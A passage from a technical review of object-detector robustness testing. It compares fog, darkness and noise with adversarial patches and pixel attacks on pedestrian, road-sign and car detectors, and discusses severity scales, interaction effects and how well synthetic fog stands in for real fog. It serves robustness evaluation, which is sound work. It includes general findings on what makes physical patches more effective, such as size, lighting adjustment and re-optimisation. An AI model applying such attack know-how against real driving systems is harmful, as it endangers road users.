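Distortions with equal visual change weren't equally hard for people. At a visual change of 0.6, people had already lost accuracy under colour jitter but not under defocus blur. Similarly, smoke and dust of equal contrast weren't equally hard for detectors.

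*Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* reports that, on COCO, corruptions from robustness benchmarks generally lowered detection performance more than distortions from image-quality research, which may leave the structure of objects intact. This is only weak evidence about distance, because the comparison uses nominal severity levels, which the two traditions space differently.

If an attacker may change an image in any way up to a distance d, the foggy image at distance d is one of the attacker's options. So by construction, the worst attack within that distance does at least as much damage as the fog, whatever the detector. If fog does more damage in a test, the attack used was not the strongest one allowed.

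The size of the gap is still informative. If fog at some distance lowers recall by 0.05 and the worst case at the same distance lowers it by 0.70, the detector has weaknesses that this kind of fog doesn't expose.

In practice, the pixel changes made by fog and by attacks barely overlap in size. If a pedestrian's coat has brightness 0.2 and the fog has brightness 0.8, fog that changes the coat by no more than 4/255 lets through at least 97% of its light. At the lightest level of Foggy Cityscapes, the pedestrian would have to be within about 5 metres of the camera. Any fog that would trouble a driver changes pixels by far more than the usual attack budgets allow, and an attack with a budget that large would be conspicuous.

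### Equal loss of performance

The tester can also match the levels by their effect. If fog with a visibility of 300 metres and a patch covering 5% of the body each lower recall by 0.20, they count as equally severe.

Matching levels of fog and patch attack by the loss they cause cannot show whether the detector withstands fog better than patches, because the matching always makes the two losses equal.

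Matching the levels on one detector and testing another avoids the circularity. Suppose the two conditions above each lower a reference detector's recall by 0.20, while the same fog lowers a second detector's recall by 0.10 and the same patch lowers it by 0.35. The second detector is therefore more sensitive to the patch, relative to fog, than the reference is. Hendrycks and Dietterich used the same idea when they divided each network's errors by those of an older network.

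The result depends on the reference detector, though. A reference that is unusually good in fog needs thick fog to lose 0.20, which makes other detectors look weak in fog. A patch optimised on the reference may also transfer poorly to the second detector, so the tester should recompute it for each detector within the same limits.

Equal loss in one metric can also hide different failures. *Fluently Lying* (2026) defines a quality corruption index for this purpose:

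QCI = relative drop in mAP (%) − relative drop in the number of detections (%).

On conventional neural-network detectors, mAP and the number of boxes usually fall by similar percentages, so the index stays near zero. But the paper also reports an index of 63 at a budget of 8. A 70% fall in mAP with only a 7% fall in the number of boxes would give that value. In that case, the detector would still output almost as many boxes as before, but most of them would be wrong.

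*SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* illustrates a similar contrast with a single photograph. The detector Deformable DETR missed most of the objects under blur and fog, but reported objects that weren't there under a pixel attack. One photograph proves little, but it shows why a tester who matches fog and attack by mAP may be treating missed pedestrians as equivalent to false detections. Matching by recall at a fixed threshold at least limits the comparison to missed objects.

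### Likelihood in operation

Operators mostly care about how often a condition will occur, and weather records can supply that frequency for fog. If visibility is below 150 metres for 1% of driving hours, fog that thick is a 1-in-100 condition, and the operator can compare it with a 1-in-100 level of darkness.

A report should include the assumed frequencies, just as it should include the weights in an average. Hu and colleagues sampled their software settings with equal probability but note that heavy snow may matter less for cars in the tropics. Shen and colleagues give every amount of visual change equal weight but suggest favouring snow for a system that runs in the Arctic.

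How often an adversarial patch appears depends on who wants to use it, what it costs and whether it works, so a patch has no natural frequency to compare with that of fog. If a detector fails at a patch size of 2%, attackers have a reason to print patches of that size. If engineers then fix the weakness, attackers have a reason to print something else. Past frequency is a poor guide to future attacks because attackers, unlike fog, react to the detector.

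The tester can calculate how common attacks would have to be to cause as many misses as fog. Suppose 100 out of 10,000 pedestrians appear in thick fog, where recall is 0.60, so the detector misses 40 of them. If recall under attack is 0.05, the detector would miss the same number when 42 pedestrians, or about 0.4% of the total, were attacked. An operator may not know the true rate of attack, but may be able to judge whether 0.4% is plausible.

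This calculation treats every miss alike, but an attacker can choose the victim and the moment, and a patch that defeats one car will probably defeat every car with the same software. An operator worried about a single targeted failure needs the recall under attack, without multiplying it by how often attacks occur.

None of these scales puts fog and attack on one axis, so it is better to leave each drop level in its own unit. The statement "Recall falls below 0.70 at a visibility of 250 metres, and at a patch covering 3% of the body" gives an operator two usable limits without implying that either is higher.

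### The same parameter, drawn or searched

Part of the apparent difference between fog and attack arises because fog is measured by its average effect and attack by its worst case. A tester can measure both the average and the worst case for a purely natural parameter, such as the sun's angle above the horizon.

Let r(θ) be the recall over all scenes with the sun at angle θ. The average case is

E over θ drawn from P of r(θ),

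where P describes how often each angle occurs. The worst single angle gives

min over θ of r(θ).

An attack on pixels usually goes further and searches separately for each image. The equivalent here is to find the worst angle for every scene and then average:

E over scenes of ( min over θ of "the pedestrian is found" ),

with 1 for found and 0 for missed. An invented example with one pedestrian per scene shows how far these can differ:

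| Sun angle | 10° | 30° | 50° | 70° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scene 1 | missed | found | found | found |
| Scene 2 | found | missed | found | found |
| Scene 3 | found | found | missed | found |
| Scene 4 | found | found | found | missed |
| Recall | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Recall is 0.75 both on average and at the worst single angle. It falls to 0 if the search can pick a different angle for each scene, even though every image is an ordinary photograph in sunlight.

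Existing searches of this kind include the PAST method for self-driving cars and the sticker search by Wei and colleagues. *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* cites work that turned snow into an attack on models that estimate motion. Such a search is an attack that uses natural-looking images, as is picking the worst of a thousand fog renderings.

A fair comparison therefore has to separate the kind of change from the way of choosing it:

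| | Drawn at random | Searched for the worst |
|---|---|---|
| Fog, sunlight, viewpoint | Ordinary corruption test | Search over natural conditions |
| Patch or pixel change | Matched control | Attack |

Most benchmarks compare the top left cell with the bottom right, so two things change at once. If a detector's recall is 0.80 in random fog and 0.20 under attack, the gap may be due to the optimised pattern or to the search. Testers can separate these explanations by filling in the other two cells. The simulated scenes of *PADetBench* would suit the top row, because a tester could pick the worst weather and viewing angle for each vehicle from existing images.

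Natural failures and pixel attacks still differ in how likely they are to occur by chance. Suppose a detector misses a pedestrian only when the sun is within a particular band of 2 degrees out of 90. If all angles are equally likely, the chance of falling in that band is 2.2% for a single encounter, but about 89% for at least one of 100 independent encounters. Random camera noise would practically never reproduce an optimised pixel pattern. Testers who search over natural conditions should therefore report the width of the failing region as well as the worst value. An operator can expect to encounter a wide region without any attacker, but a very narrow one matters mainly if somebody can choose the time of day.

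The search is also less likely to find the failure if the band is narrow. A tester who uses steps of 10 degrees has only a 20% chance of testing an angle inside a 2-degree band.

### Do the same detectors withstand both?

Even without a common scale, a tester can rank detectors by how well they withstand fog, rank them again by how well they withstand attack, and compare the two rankings. If the rankings agreed, a corruption test could replace an attack that takes much more compute.

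The 61 detectors in DetecBench, the detection half of the May 2025 benchmark, allow such a comparison. The developers used two worst-case scores on the same COCO images:

- Reliability is the lowest mAP under two standard pixel attacks, PGD and a version without the random start, with a budget of 8/255 and 20 steps.
- Generalisation is the lowest mAP under any of 23 corruptions at severity 3. The benchmark includes 25, but two kinds of video compression took too much computing on some detectors.

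Detectors' scores on their worst corruption showed no correlation with their scores under attack.

This is weaker evidence of independence than it sounds, because the developers say the generalisation scores are so low that they hardly allow any conclusions. The scores are low because the measure keeps only the lowest result across all corruptions. Most corruptions left the detectors with reasonable scores, but two kinds of motion blur and the depth-based fog made them fail almost completely.

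When all scores are close to zero, the differences between detectors may be mostly noise, and noise hides correlation. A standard formula gives the size of this effect:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(q₁ × q₂),

where q₁ and q₂ are the shares of the variation in each score that reflect real differences between detectors. With a true correlation of 0.8 and shares of 0.3 each, the observed correlation would be about 0.24. With 61 detectors, that is just too small to distinguish from zero by the usual 5% standard.

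The same paper's results for segmentation models, which label every pixel, show that the choice of attack matters. An L∞ budget of 8/255 made almost all of the 76 models fail completely, and the developers call it too strong for studying correlations. An L2 attack reduced performance less, and with it the developers found a positive but not strong correlation between the two kinds of robustness. They didn't report a comparable L2 test for detectors.

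In support of their conclusion, the developers say that their findings also hold for averages instead of worst cases, and the average over all corruptions is less likely to be near zero. The TOOD architecture also supports it. TOOD generalised rather well to corruptions, but its reliability was relatively high with the Swin feature extractor and among the lowest with ConvNeXt. More generally, detectors with transformer-based feature extractors did clearly better under corruption but only marginally better under attack.

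The comparison may also omit some of the strongest detectors. The developers say they lacked the computing power to attack Co-DETR and MM Grounding DINO, the two that generalised best, but another passage lists MM Grounding DINO among the detectors that did well under attack. Leaving out the top of one ranking makes it harder to see whether it correlates with the other.

The two scores also measure different kinds of worst case. The attack searches for the worst pattern for each image separately, but the corruption score uses the single worst corruption for the whole dataset, such as the worst sun angle. The attacks are also generic, so the developers could use one method on every architecture, but the attacks may make a detector report nonexistent objects instead of missing real ones.

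Findings on image classifiers from 2019 were mixed but compatible. Hendrycks and Dietterich found that a defence against attacks still gave substantial protection against common corruptions, even though attackers had learned to bypass it. *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* concluded that the two are independent. The bypassed defence is consistent with this, because it gave one kind of robustness without the other. Both studies are too old, and too far from object detection, to settle the matter for current detectors.

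#### A better test of the correlation

Drop levels would suit this question better than scores at a single strength. If one detector drops at a budget of 0.5/255 and another at 3/255, their drop levels differ clearly, even though both may score close to zero at 8/255. The tester would find each detector's drop level in fog and under an attack that makes it miss pedestrians, using the same scenes and recall criterion. The tester would then correlate the two levels across detectors.

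Differences in clean recall alone can produce a correlation between the two drop levels. A detector that starts at a recall of 0.95 has further to fall before it reaches 0.70 than one that starts at 0.75, both in fog and under attack. In DetecBench, most detectors with a higher clean mAP also did better under a weak single-step attack, but this pattern largely disappeared under the 20-step attacks. The tester should therefore also compare detectors with similar clean recall, or remove the effect of clean recall statistically.

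The number of detectors limits what such a test can show. With 20 detectors, an observed correlation of 0.4 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.05 to 0.72, which includes both no relation and a strong one. With 61, the interval runs from about 0.17 to 0.59. If many of the detectors share a feature extractor, such as the same ResNet, their results aren't independent and even these intervals are too narrow.

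## What happens when poor conditions and an attack coincide?

A printed patch can do more harm in the dark even though it disturbs the detector less. The pattern loses contrast in poor light, but the detector also gives the pedestrian a lower confidence score, so a smaller disturbance is enough to cause a miss. Suppose a detector accepts boxes with a confidence of at least 0.5. In daylight, it gives a pedestrian 0.90 without a patch and 0.70 with one. After a loss of three stops, the scores are 0.58 and 0.48. The patch lowers confidence by half as much as in daylight, but the detector now misses the pedestrian because the score falls below 0.5.

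A pixel attack changes the finished image, so darkness doesn't weaken it in this way. If a coat and the wall behind it differ by 100 brightness steps in daylight, they differ by about 40 after a loss of 2.9 stops. A 4-step change to the pixels is then 10% of that difference instead of 4%. Darkness therefore probably helps a pixel attack more than it helps a patch.

### The darkness example with a patch

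Suppose the 400 pedestrians from the earlier darkness example now wear an attack patch, or a harmless patch of the same size in the same place. The recalls are again invented:

| Stops of light lost | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall, no patch | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.03 |
| Recall, harmless patch | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.02 |
| Recall, attack patch | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
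| Loss from covering | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Loss from the attack pattern | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Total loss as a share of recall without a patch | 9% | 11% | 23% | 45% | 60% | 67% |

Recall falls to the required 0.70 at 2.4 stops without a patch, at 2 + 0.07/0.27 = 2.26 stops with the harmless patch, and at 1 + 0.08/0.16 = 1.5 stops with the attack patch. The attack patch therefore lowers the drop level by 0.9 stops, of which 0.14 comes from covering part of the body and 0.76 from the pattern.

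Testing darkness and the patch separately would have missed the problem. Darkening the scene by 2 stops lowers recall by 0.10 without the patch, and the patch lowers it by 0.08 in full light. Subtracting both drops from 0.90 gives a predicted recall of 0.72, which meets the requirement, but the actual recall with both is 0.62.

The patch reduces recall most at 3 stops, where many pedestrians are only just above the detection threshold and a small drop in confidence is enough to lose them. In full light, most are well above it. At 5 stops, the detector finds only 12 people even without a patch, so the patch can remove few detections.

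The loss as a share of the remaining recall keeps rising, from 9% to 67%. An operator who counts missed pedestrians needs the absolute loss, which is 100 people at 3 stops and 8 at 5 stops. For an attacker who wants to hide one particular person, the relative loss matters more, because it approximates the chance that the patch hides someone whom the detector would otherwise have found. (For the pattern alone, measured against the harmless patch, the relative loss is 53% at 4 stops and 50% at 5. The last figure compares 8 detected pedestrians with 4, so the dip means nothing.)

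The size of the shift also depends on the required recall. At a required recall of 0.45, the drop level moves from 3.3 to 2.5 stops, a shift of about 0.75 stops instead of 0.9. A reported shift is therefore incomplete without the required recall.

### Patches under controlled lamps

An experiment with a green vase shows that lighting can change the effect of merely covering an object. In *Robust Assessment of Real-World Adversarial Examples*, Jefferson and Ortiz Marrero (2020) placed the vase 1 to 20 inches behind a clear plastic sheet. They stuck a 2-inch square on the sheet, either plain white paper or one of three patches optimised against YOLOv2. They lit the scene with a halogen bulb or a slightly brighter LED bulb, kept the camera's exposure fixed, and ran the detector on 500 frames per condition.

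The table shows the number of frames, out of 500, in which the vase was detected, with the vase 10 inches behind the sheet and the square in the centre. The researchers optimised two of the patches to lower both the vase's class score and its objectness, the score for containing any object. They optimised the third to lower objectness alone.

| Square on the sheet | Halogen | LED |
|---|---|---|
| None | 500 | 500 |
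| White paper | 0 | 456 |
| Both scores, images from two collections | 0 | 27 |
| Both scores, images from one collection | 0 | 0 |
| Objectness alone | 30 | 500 |

Under the halogen bulb, white paper hid the vase in every frame, so the optimised patches' success under that bulb is not evidence that their patterns worked. Under the LED, white paper hid the vase in 44 frames and the two-collection patch hid it in 473, so most of that patch's effect must come from its pattern.

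Jefferson and Ortiz Marrero score each patch by how much it lowers the detection rate compared with no patch, averaged over all 20 combinations of distance, position and bulb. Splitting their counts by bulb gives the two-collection patch 0.71 under halogen and 0.37 under LED. The white paper's score fell by almost as much, from 0.39 to 0.09, so the pattern's lead over paper barely changed (0.31 under halogen and 0.28 under LED). The one-collection patch had the same lead under halogen but only 0.05 under LED, partly because the count includes both boxes that YOLOv2 drew on the vase in one condition.

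These figures come from one vase, and 500 frames of a motionless scene are nearly a single observation. The bulbs differ in colour as well as brightness, so the cause of the difference is unclear. The experiment still shows that testers need to measure a harmless control patch under every lamp, because a control result from one lamp may be badly wrong for another.

Schack, Petrovic and Saukh (2024), in *Breaking the Illusion*, varied the light in finer steps. They photographed a fixed indoor scene at 4 to 61 lux, a range of almost four stops, again with fixed exposure. One printed patch targeting YOLOv3 stood beside the objects. Dimming the room had little effect on the patch, but it stopped working once the image was overexposed, because its light areas then reach the maximum pixel value and merge, which destroys the pattern.

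A second patch, placed on the objects themselves, targeted YOLOv5. The table gives the detector's average confidence in three patched objects, so a low number means a strong attack:

| Brightness | Person | Bottle | Tennis racket |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 lux | 0.54 | 0.26 | 0.00 |
| 10 lux | 0.40 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| 15 lux | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.38 |
| 25 lux | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.60 |
| 61 lux | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.71 |

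The patch was clearly less effective in the dark on the picture of a person. At 4 lux, the detector's confidence was 0.63, close to the 0.70 it gave the person without a patch in normal light. Its confidence in the bottle also rose as the room got darker, but only to 0.37 at 4 lux, so it would still have missed the bottle at a threshold of 0.5.

The tennis racket shows the opposite trend, but this is hard to interpret because the table doesn't give the detector's confidence without the patch at each brightness. The zero at 6 lux could mean that the patch became stronger or that the detector can't find a racket in such poor light anyway. Schack and colleagues say the different behaviours need further testing.

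They also tried to reproduce the lighting effects in software. The patch beside the objects worked about equally well at every digital brightness, so a test on edited photographs would have missed the failure under overexposure. Coloured light was even harder to imitate. In one scene, YOLOv3 scored an mAP of 0.40 under a real coloured lamp but 0.14 on the closest digital match, so the software made the patch look much more harmful than it was. Testers who combine a patch with simulated light should therefore check at least a few combinations with a real lamp.

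### Road signs in street photographs

Street photographs already contain many kinds of light, and a pasted patch has to match the light in each one. Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues (2022), in *REAP*, prepared 14,651 road signs from such photographs for this purpose. Their software fits each patch to the sign's angle and changes each patch value P to

αP + β.

The software estimates α and β from the sign's pixel values. β is the 20th percentile, and α is the difference between the 80th and 20th percentiles. If these percentiles are 0.10 and 0.30 on a shaded sign, α is 0.20. Black areas of the patch then become 0.10, white areas become 0.30, and the patch keeps a fifth of its original contrast.

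The table shows the share of signs that three detectors missed or put in the wrong class. The attacker knew each detector completely but had to use one patch for all signs of a class:

| Patch | Faster R-CNN | YOLOF | DINO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 18.5% | 14.1% |
| 10 × 10 inches | 15.4% | 33.7% | 32.0% |
| 10 × 20 inches | 22.4% | 42.7% | 35.4% |
| Two of 10 × 20 inches | 50.0% | 72.8% | 62.8% |

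The attack failed on most signs with the two smaller patch sizes. Hingun and colleagues conclude that patches may be less of a threat than earlier work suggested. But that conclusion depends on patch size, because the detectors missed at least half of the signs with the largest patches. The table also doesn't include results for a harmless patch, so some of the rise in missed signs may be due to the patch simply covering part of the sign.

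Lighting and the patch's position affected the attack most, while the exact perspective mattered somewhat less. When the researchers left out the lighting adjustment, the attack success rate rose by 23 percentage points for YOLOF and 14 for Faster R-CNN. The comparison is between a patch that matches the light on the sign and one that usually looks too bright for it, so it doesn't measure how darkness changes an attack. But a tester who pastes an unadjusted patch onto photographs taken at dusk would probably overstate how well the attack works.

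A tester could use the same data to answer the question about darkness more directly by grouping the signs by α and comparing an attack patch with a shuffled one in each group. The groups would contain different signs, so sign size and distance would also have to be similar across them.

### Cars seen from above

*Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2021) tests adversarial patches against a YOLOv3 car detector, with a random pattern as a control in both good and bad weather. The patches were either placed on car roofs or laid as strips on the ground around a car. The researchers used Automold to add snow, rain, fog, autumn leaves and changes in sunlight. The score is the average relative fall in objectness, so 0.70 means that cars lost an average of 70% of their original objectness score.

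| Scene and patch | Attack, clear | Control, clear | Attack, weather | Control, weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Side street, roof | 0.712 | 0.290 | 0.615 | 0.303 |
| Side street, around the car | 0.814 | 0.220 | 0.706 | 0.291 |
| Car park, roof | 0.878 | 0.513 | 0.768 | 0.294 |

Weather reduced the pattern's own effect (the attack's effect minus the control's) from 0.42 to 0.31 for the roof patch in the side street and from 0.59 to 0.42 for the strips, but raised it from 0.37 to 0.47 in the car park. The attack columns suggest that weather weakened all three attacks, but in the car park it weakened the random pattern even more. Since the test mixes several kinds of weather, it can't show which of them caused the difference.

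Du and colleagues also printed patches and filmed them from a tenth-floor balcony. A grey car's objectness score fell to 25% of normal in the sun and 26% in the shade, while a white car's fell to 29% and 20%. Shade therefore made almost no difference to the patch's effect on the grey car and may have strengthened it on the white one. There was no printed control, so the white car's result could also come from covering the car rather than from the patch's pattern.

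### Why two simulator benchmarks disagree

*PADetBench* concludes that physical conditions easily sway an attack's effect. But Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the Physical World Adversarial Robustness of Vehicle Detection*, found that results in the same scene were similar in different weather. They tested three camouflage textures on one model of car, using their DCI dataset, also made with CARLA. An earlier workshop paper on DCI, *Benchmarking the Physical-world Adversarial Robustness of Vehicle Detection*, reports the same finding.

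Much of this disagreement arises because the benchmarks count different things as conditions. *PADetBench*'s conclusion covers distance, viewing angle and place as well as weather, whereas the DCI finding covers weather alone. DCI also shows large differences between scenes. The textures lowered YOLOv3's AP by an average of 26 points on one straight road but by only 7 in a left turn.

The weather in DCI's scenes also covers a narrow range: a clear noon, a clear night and a wet, cloudy sunset, compared with ten weather conditions in *PADetBench*. DCI may understate the effect of bad weather on the car, because a second program renders the car and pastes it into the CARLA scene. That program receives the position and lighting from CARLA, but the list of transferred settings doesn't include fog or rain. Any fog between the camera and the car would therefore probably appear on the background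 but not on the car.

The evidence for similar results is also thin. It comes mainly from precision-recall curves for a car leaving a parking lot, a scene where YOLOv3's listed AP is only 23, rather than from a separate AP for each kind of weather. The published tables may also conflict. One lists an AP of 100 for YOLOv6 in a scene where another shows the attacks raising its AP by 7 points, which is impossible if the 100 is for the unattacked car.

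Both findings can therefore be correct, but neither shows how weather changes an attack's effect. To find out, one would need to measure the difference between the effects of the attack and a harmless texture in each kind of weather.

### Tests from 2026

Noise is another natural condition that can coincide with a patch. In *The Unseen Adversaries*, Kumar and Agarwal (2026) added patches to COCO images and tested five detectors with and without noise. The first three columns of figures are their mAP results, and the last is calculated from those results, as explained below.

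| Detector | Clean | Patch | Patch and noise | Noise alone, if the losses simply add |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 36.9 | 33.6 | 20.9 | 24.2 |
| YOLOv8 | 36.7 | 33.4 | 15.9 | 19.2 |
| YOLOv9 | 51.9 | 47.5 | 34.7 | 39.1 |
| YOLOv10 | 38.2 | 35.2 | 19.4 | 22.4 |
| YOLOv11 | 45.7 | 41.5 | 25.5 | 29.7 |

The patches alone lowered scores by only 3 to 4 points, which isn't surprising because their makers had optimised them against image classifiers. Adding noise lowered scores by another 13 to 18 points. But the published table has no column for noise alone, so noise may account for almost all of the combined loss.

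The last column gives the score each detector would get with noise alone if the patch had the same effect with noise as without it. For Faster R-CNN, that score is 24.2, which assumes the patch lowers the score by 3.3 points in both cases. A higher measured score would mean that noise and patch strengthen each other, and a lower one would mean that noise hides part of the patch's effect. Running the five detectors once more on noisy images without patches would be enough to find out.

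The classifier results in the same paper are better evidence of interaction. For ResNet-18, the attack success rate rose from 46% with the patch alone to 78% with the patch and Gaussian noise. This rate seems to count only cases where the classifier chose the attacker's intended class, since AlexNet was wrong on 92% of patched images but had an attack success rate of 26%. Noise alone causes errors but would rarely lead a classifier to that particular class, so the rise suggests that noise makes these patches more effective. Whether the same holds for detectors remains open.

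In *RESBev*, Zhuo, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested driving systems that combine images from six cameras into an overhead map of the surroundings. They applied seven natural disturbances and three pixel attacks, each at three severities. Their method, RESBev, predicts the current map from the previous one and the car's movement, then uses the prediction to select reliable information from the damaged images. The table shows the dataset's detection score for one system, BEVFormer, averaged over the severities. The budgets ranged from 1/255 to 4/255 for PGD and from 4/255 to 16/255 for C&W, an attack that uses a different optimisation method.

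| | Clean | Fog | Dark | PGD | C&W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFormer | 51.8 | 34.8 | 26.7 | 28.2 | 22.8 |
| BEVFormer with RESBev | 53.3 | 51.4 | 51.3 | 50.2 | 49.9 |

Darkness and PGD lowered the original system's score by about the same amount, but the averages don't show where the loss occurs. The three levels of darkness multiply the stored pixel values by 0.85, 0.325 and 0.3, which correspond to losses of about 0.5, 3.6 and 3.8 stops. The last two levels are almost the same, and the score could drop anywhere in the wide gap between them and the first.

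These results come from applying each disturbance on its own, so they can't show whether RESBev would still recover from an attack in the dark. In a separate test, Zhuo and colleagues kept one disturbance going for 50 steps, and the score with fog barely changed. A harder test would start with a foggy sequence and add an attack partway through, when the previous maps already depend on damaged images. The attacker should also optimise against the whole system, including the prediction.

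### One attack for all conditions, or a new one for each

A patch that fails at night may fail only because its maker optimised it for daylight. Let r(c, δ) be the recall in condition c with patch δ, and let δ₀ be the patch that works best in daylight. A fixed attack gives

r(c, δ₀),

while an attack re-optimised for each condition gives

min over δ of r(c, δ).

If the search is perfect, the second value can't be higher than the first, because the attacker could always reuse the daylight patch. In the darkness example, suppose the patch was made for daylight, and re-optimising it lowers recall from 0.78 to 0.76 at 1 stop and from 0.62 to 0.55 at 2 stops. The drop level then falls from 1.5 stops to 1 + 0.06/0.21 ≈ 1.3 stops.

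The choice of patch can even reverse the apparent interaction between poor conditions and the attack. In tests by Schack and colleagues, the patch on the person lost most of its effect in the dark, but one with larger shapes or stronger contrast might have worked there. Their result shows only that darkness can defeat the patch they tested.

Hingun and colleagues measured how much an attacker gains by making a separate 10 × 10 inch patch for every sign. They did this with detectors trained to resist patches, using a simpler version of their benchmark with 11 classes of sign:

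| Detector trained against patches | Success, one patch per class | Success, one patch per sign |
|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 5.1% | 16.0% |
| YOLOF | 17.7% | 28.2% |
| DINO | 0.1% | 2.7% |

A patch made for one sign can be fitted to that sign's angle, size and background as well as its lighting, so the gain from fitting it to lighting alone is probably smaller than the 3 to 11 points in the table.

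An attacker can also optimise one patch for its average effect across many simulated conditions. Du and colleagues optimised roof patches with simulated weather, but these did worse than the ordinary patches even in that weather, scoring 0.558 against 0.615 in the side street and 0.693 against 0.768 in the car park. An ideal search for the best patch in that weather would have at least matched the ordinary patch, so the search probably got stuck or gave too much weight to other goals, such as printable colours. When Hingun and colleagues varied colour and added noise during optimisation, the share of signs that Faster R-CNN missed stayed between 15.4% and 16.1%.

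A printed patch stays the same as dusk falls, so a fixed attack represents an attacker who puts up a patch and does not adjust it afterwards. An attack re-optimised for the conditions represents an attacker who knows when and where the victim will pass, and it gives the better estimate of the worst case. Re-optimising is the natural choice for a pixel attack computed on each image, because the attacker already sees the darkened image.

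If re-optimising the patch at every light level takes too much computing, a tester can make one patch for full light and another for a loss of 3 stops, then test both patches at both levels. If the 3-stop patch does clearly more damage at 3 stops than the full-light patch, the curve for the fixed attack overstates the detector's robustness there. If the full-light patch does more damage even at 3 stops, the search for the 3-stop patch was too weak.

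## Do drop levels found in a benchmark hold in operation?

A benchmark can correctly predict how detectors rank in real conditions, how much performance each one loses, or the physical level at which performance drops, such as a visibility of 100 metres. If simulated fog is always slightly thicker than its stated visibility implies, the benchmark might still rank detectors correctly, but it would overstate their losses, and they would appear to fail in thinner fog than they really do. An operating limit depends on the level at which performance drops, and there is less evidence that benchmarks predict this level correctly than there is for rankings or losses.

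### Does the ranking hold?

Testing a ranking requires real images of bad conditions, preferably with clear images of the same places. Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2021), in *ACDC*, recorded Swiss roads in fog, at night, in rain and in snow, then drove the same routes in clear daylight and matched the frames by GPS. The dataset has 4,006 images in bad conditions, about 1,000 for each condition, each paired with a clear image from roughly the same viewpoint. Annotators first labelled what they could identify in the bad image, then used the clear image and the original video to label much of what they had been unable to identify.

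These pairs only approximately share a scene, because traffic and pedestrians change between drives, and the camera was outside the windscreen in clear weather but behind it in fog, rain and snow. Sakaridis and colleagues also kept only the stretches where the condition was intense. The images can therefore be used to test a ranking, but not to find the level at which performance drops, because they don't form a series of levels.

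*Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues, 2025) compares models' scores on ACDC with their scores on Cityscapes-C at severity 3. The models, trained on clear Cityscapes images, label every pixel instead of drawing boxes.

| Synthetic corruption | Real condition | Correlation across models |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | All of ACDC | 0.76 |
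| Snow | Snow | 0.87 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.68 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.35 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.27 |

They conclude that synthetic corruptions are a reliable proxy for comparing models, though not for every type of corruption. The average correlation of 0.76 supports this, but part of it may only reflect that better models score higher on any images. Controlling for each model's score on clean images would show how much of the correlation comes from robustness.

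For fog, synthetic scores account for only about 12% of the variation in real scores (a correlation of 0.35, squared). The synthetic fog does not vary with distance, so depth-based fog might predict real scores better. The night result is weak evidence about simulated darkness, because the brightness corruption makes images lighter.

### Is the size of the loss right?

Fog chambers allow a closer comparison, because a tester can photograph the same people with and without fog. Segonne and Duthon (2023) did this in *Qualification of the PAVIN Fog and Rain Platform and Its Digital Twin*. They recorded 100 pedestrians in clear air and in artificial fog, then used software to add fog of the same recorded visibility to the clear images. The table shows YOLOv3's area under the precision-recall curve at an IoU of 0.7, with a visibility of about 23 metres:

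| Carried by the pedestrian | Clear air | Chamber fog | Simulated fog | Loss in chamber fog | Loss in simulated fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing that changes the outline | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Small accessory | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| Large accessory | 0.48 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| All pedestrians | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.15 |

Segonne and Duthon report a difference of less than 10% between real and simulated results, although their table gives 10.7% for all pedestrians. Both figures compare the scores themselves. The simulated drop in score is about two thirds larger than the real one (0.15 against 0.09), and because the scores are rounded, the excess could be anywhere from about 50% to 90%.

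They suggest improving the estimate of background luminance, the airlight A in the fog formula. Their software estimated it from the brightest 10% of pixels, which may not match the brightness of the fog in the chamber.

Making the fog look more realistic to people isn't necessarily enough. Mohamed and Huang (2026), in *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection*, asked 22 people to compare their synthetic fog with an older version on 20 scenes. The participants found the new fog more realistic in 93% of 440 judgements. But when the researchers trained detectors on synthetic fog and then on real fog, the mAP on real fog was 0.272 with the new version and 0.279 with the older one, a difference well within the variation between training runs. (For this test, both versions used the same depth estimates, so it isolates the treatment of airlight.)

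Training on synthetic fog alone didn't help on real fog either. A detector trained on clear images scored an mAP of 0.065 on real foggy photographs, while two trained on synthetic fog scored 0.063 and 0.059. The fog-trained detectors had done better than the clear-trained one on synthetic fog, so an improvement measured on synthetic fog can disappear on real fog. This is indirect evidence about benchmarks, because it concerns training and the real photographs were taken in a different country with a different camera.

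### Is the drop at the right level?

*Context-aware Bayesian Fusion for Multimodal Object Detection* (2026) adds synthetic fog with visibilities of 30, 50 and 75 metres to find where perception begins to degrade. Stating the levels in metres doesn't guarantee that they match real fog, so someone still has to check that simulated fog with 50 metres of visibility affects the detector as real fog with the same visibility does.

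The chamber experiment allows a rough check, because Segonne and Duthon grouped their foggy frames by measured visibility:

| Measured visibility | 19–21 m | 22 m | 23 m | 24–26 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area under the curve | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.64 |

The detector scored 0.51 in simulated fog with visibility fixed at 23 metres, about the same as in chamber fog at 20 or 21 metres, so the simulated level was off by 2 or 3 metres, or roughly 10%. That error is small, but the score changes quickly with visibility in this range, from only 0.08 at 10 metres to almost the clear-air score at about 25 metres. Visibility may not explain the whole trend, because the groups may contain different pedestrians at different distances.

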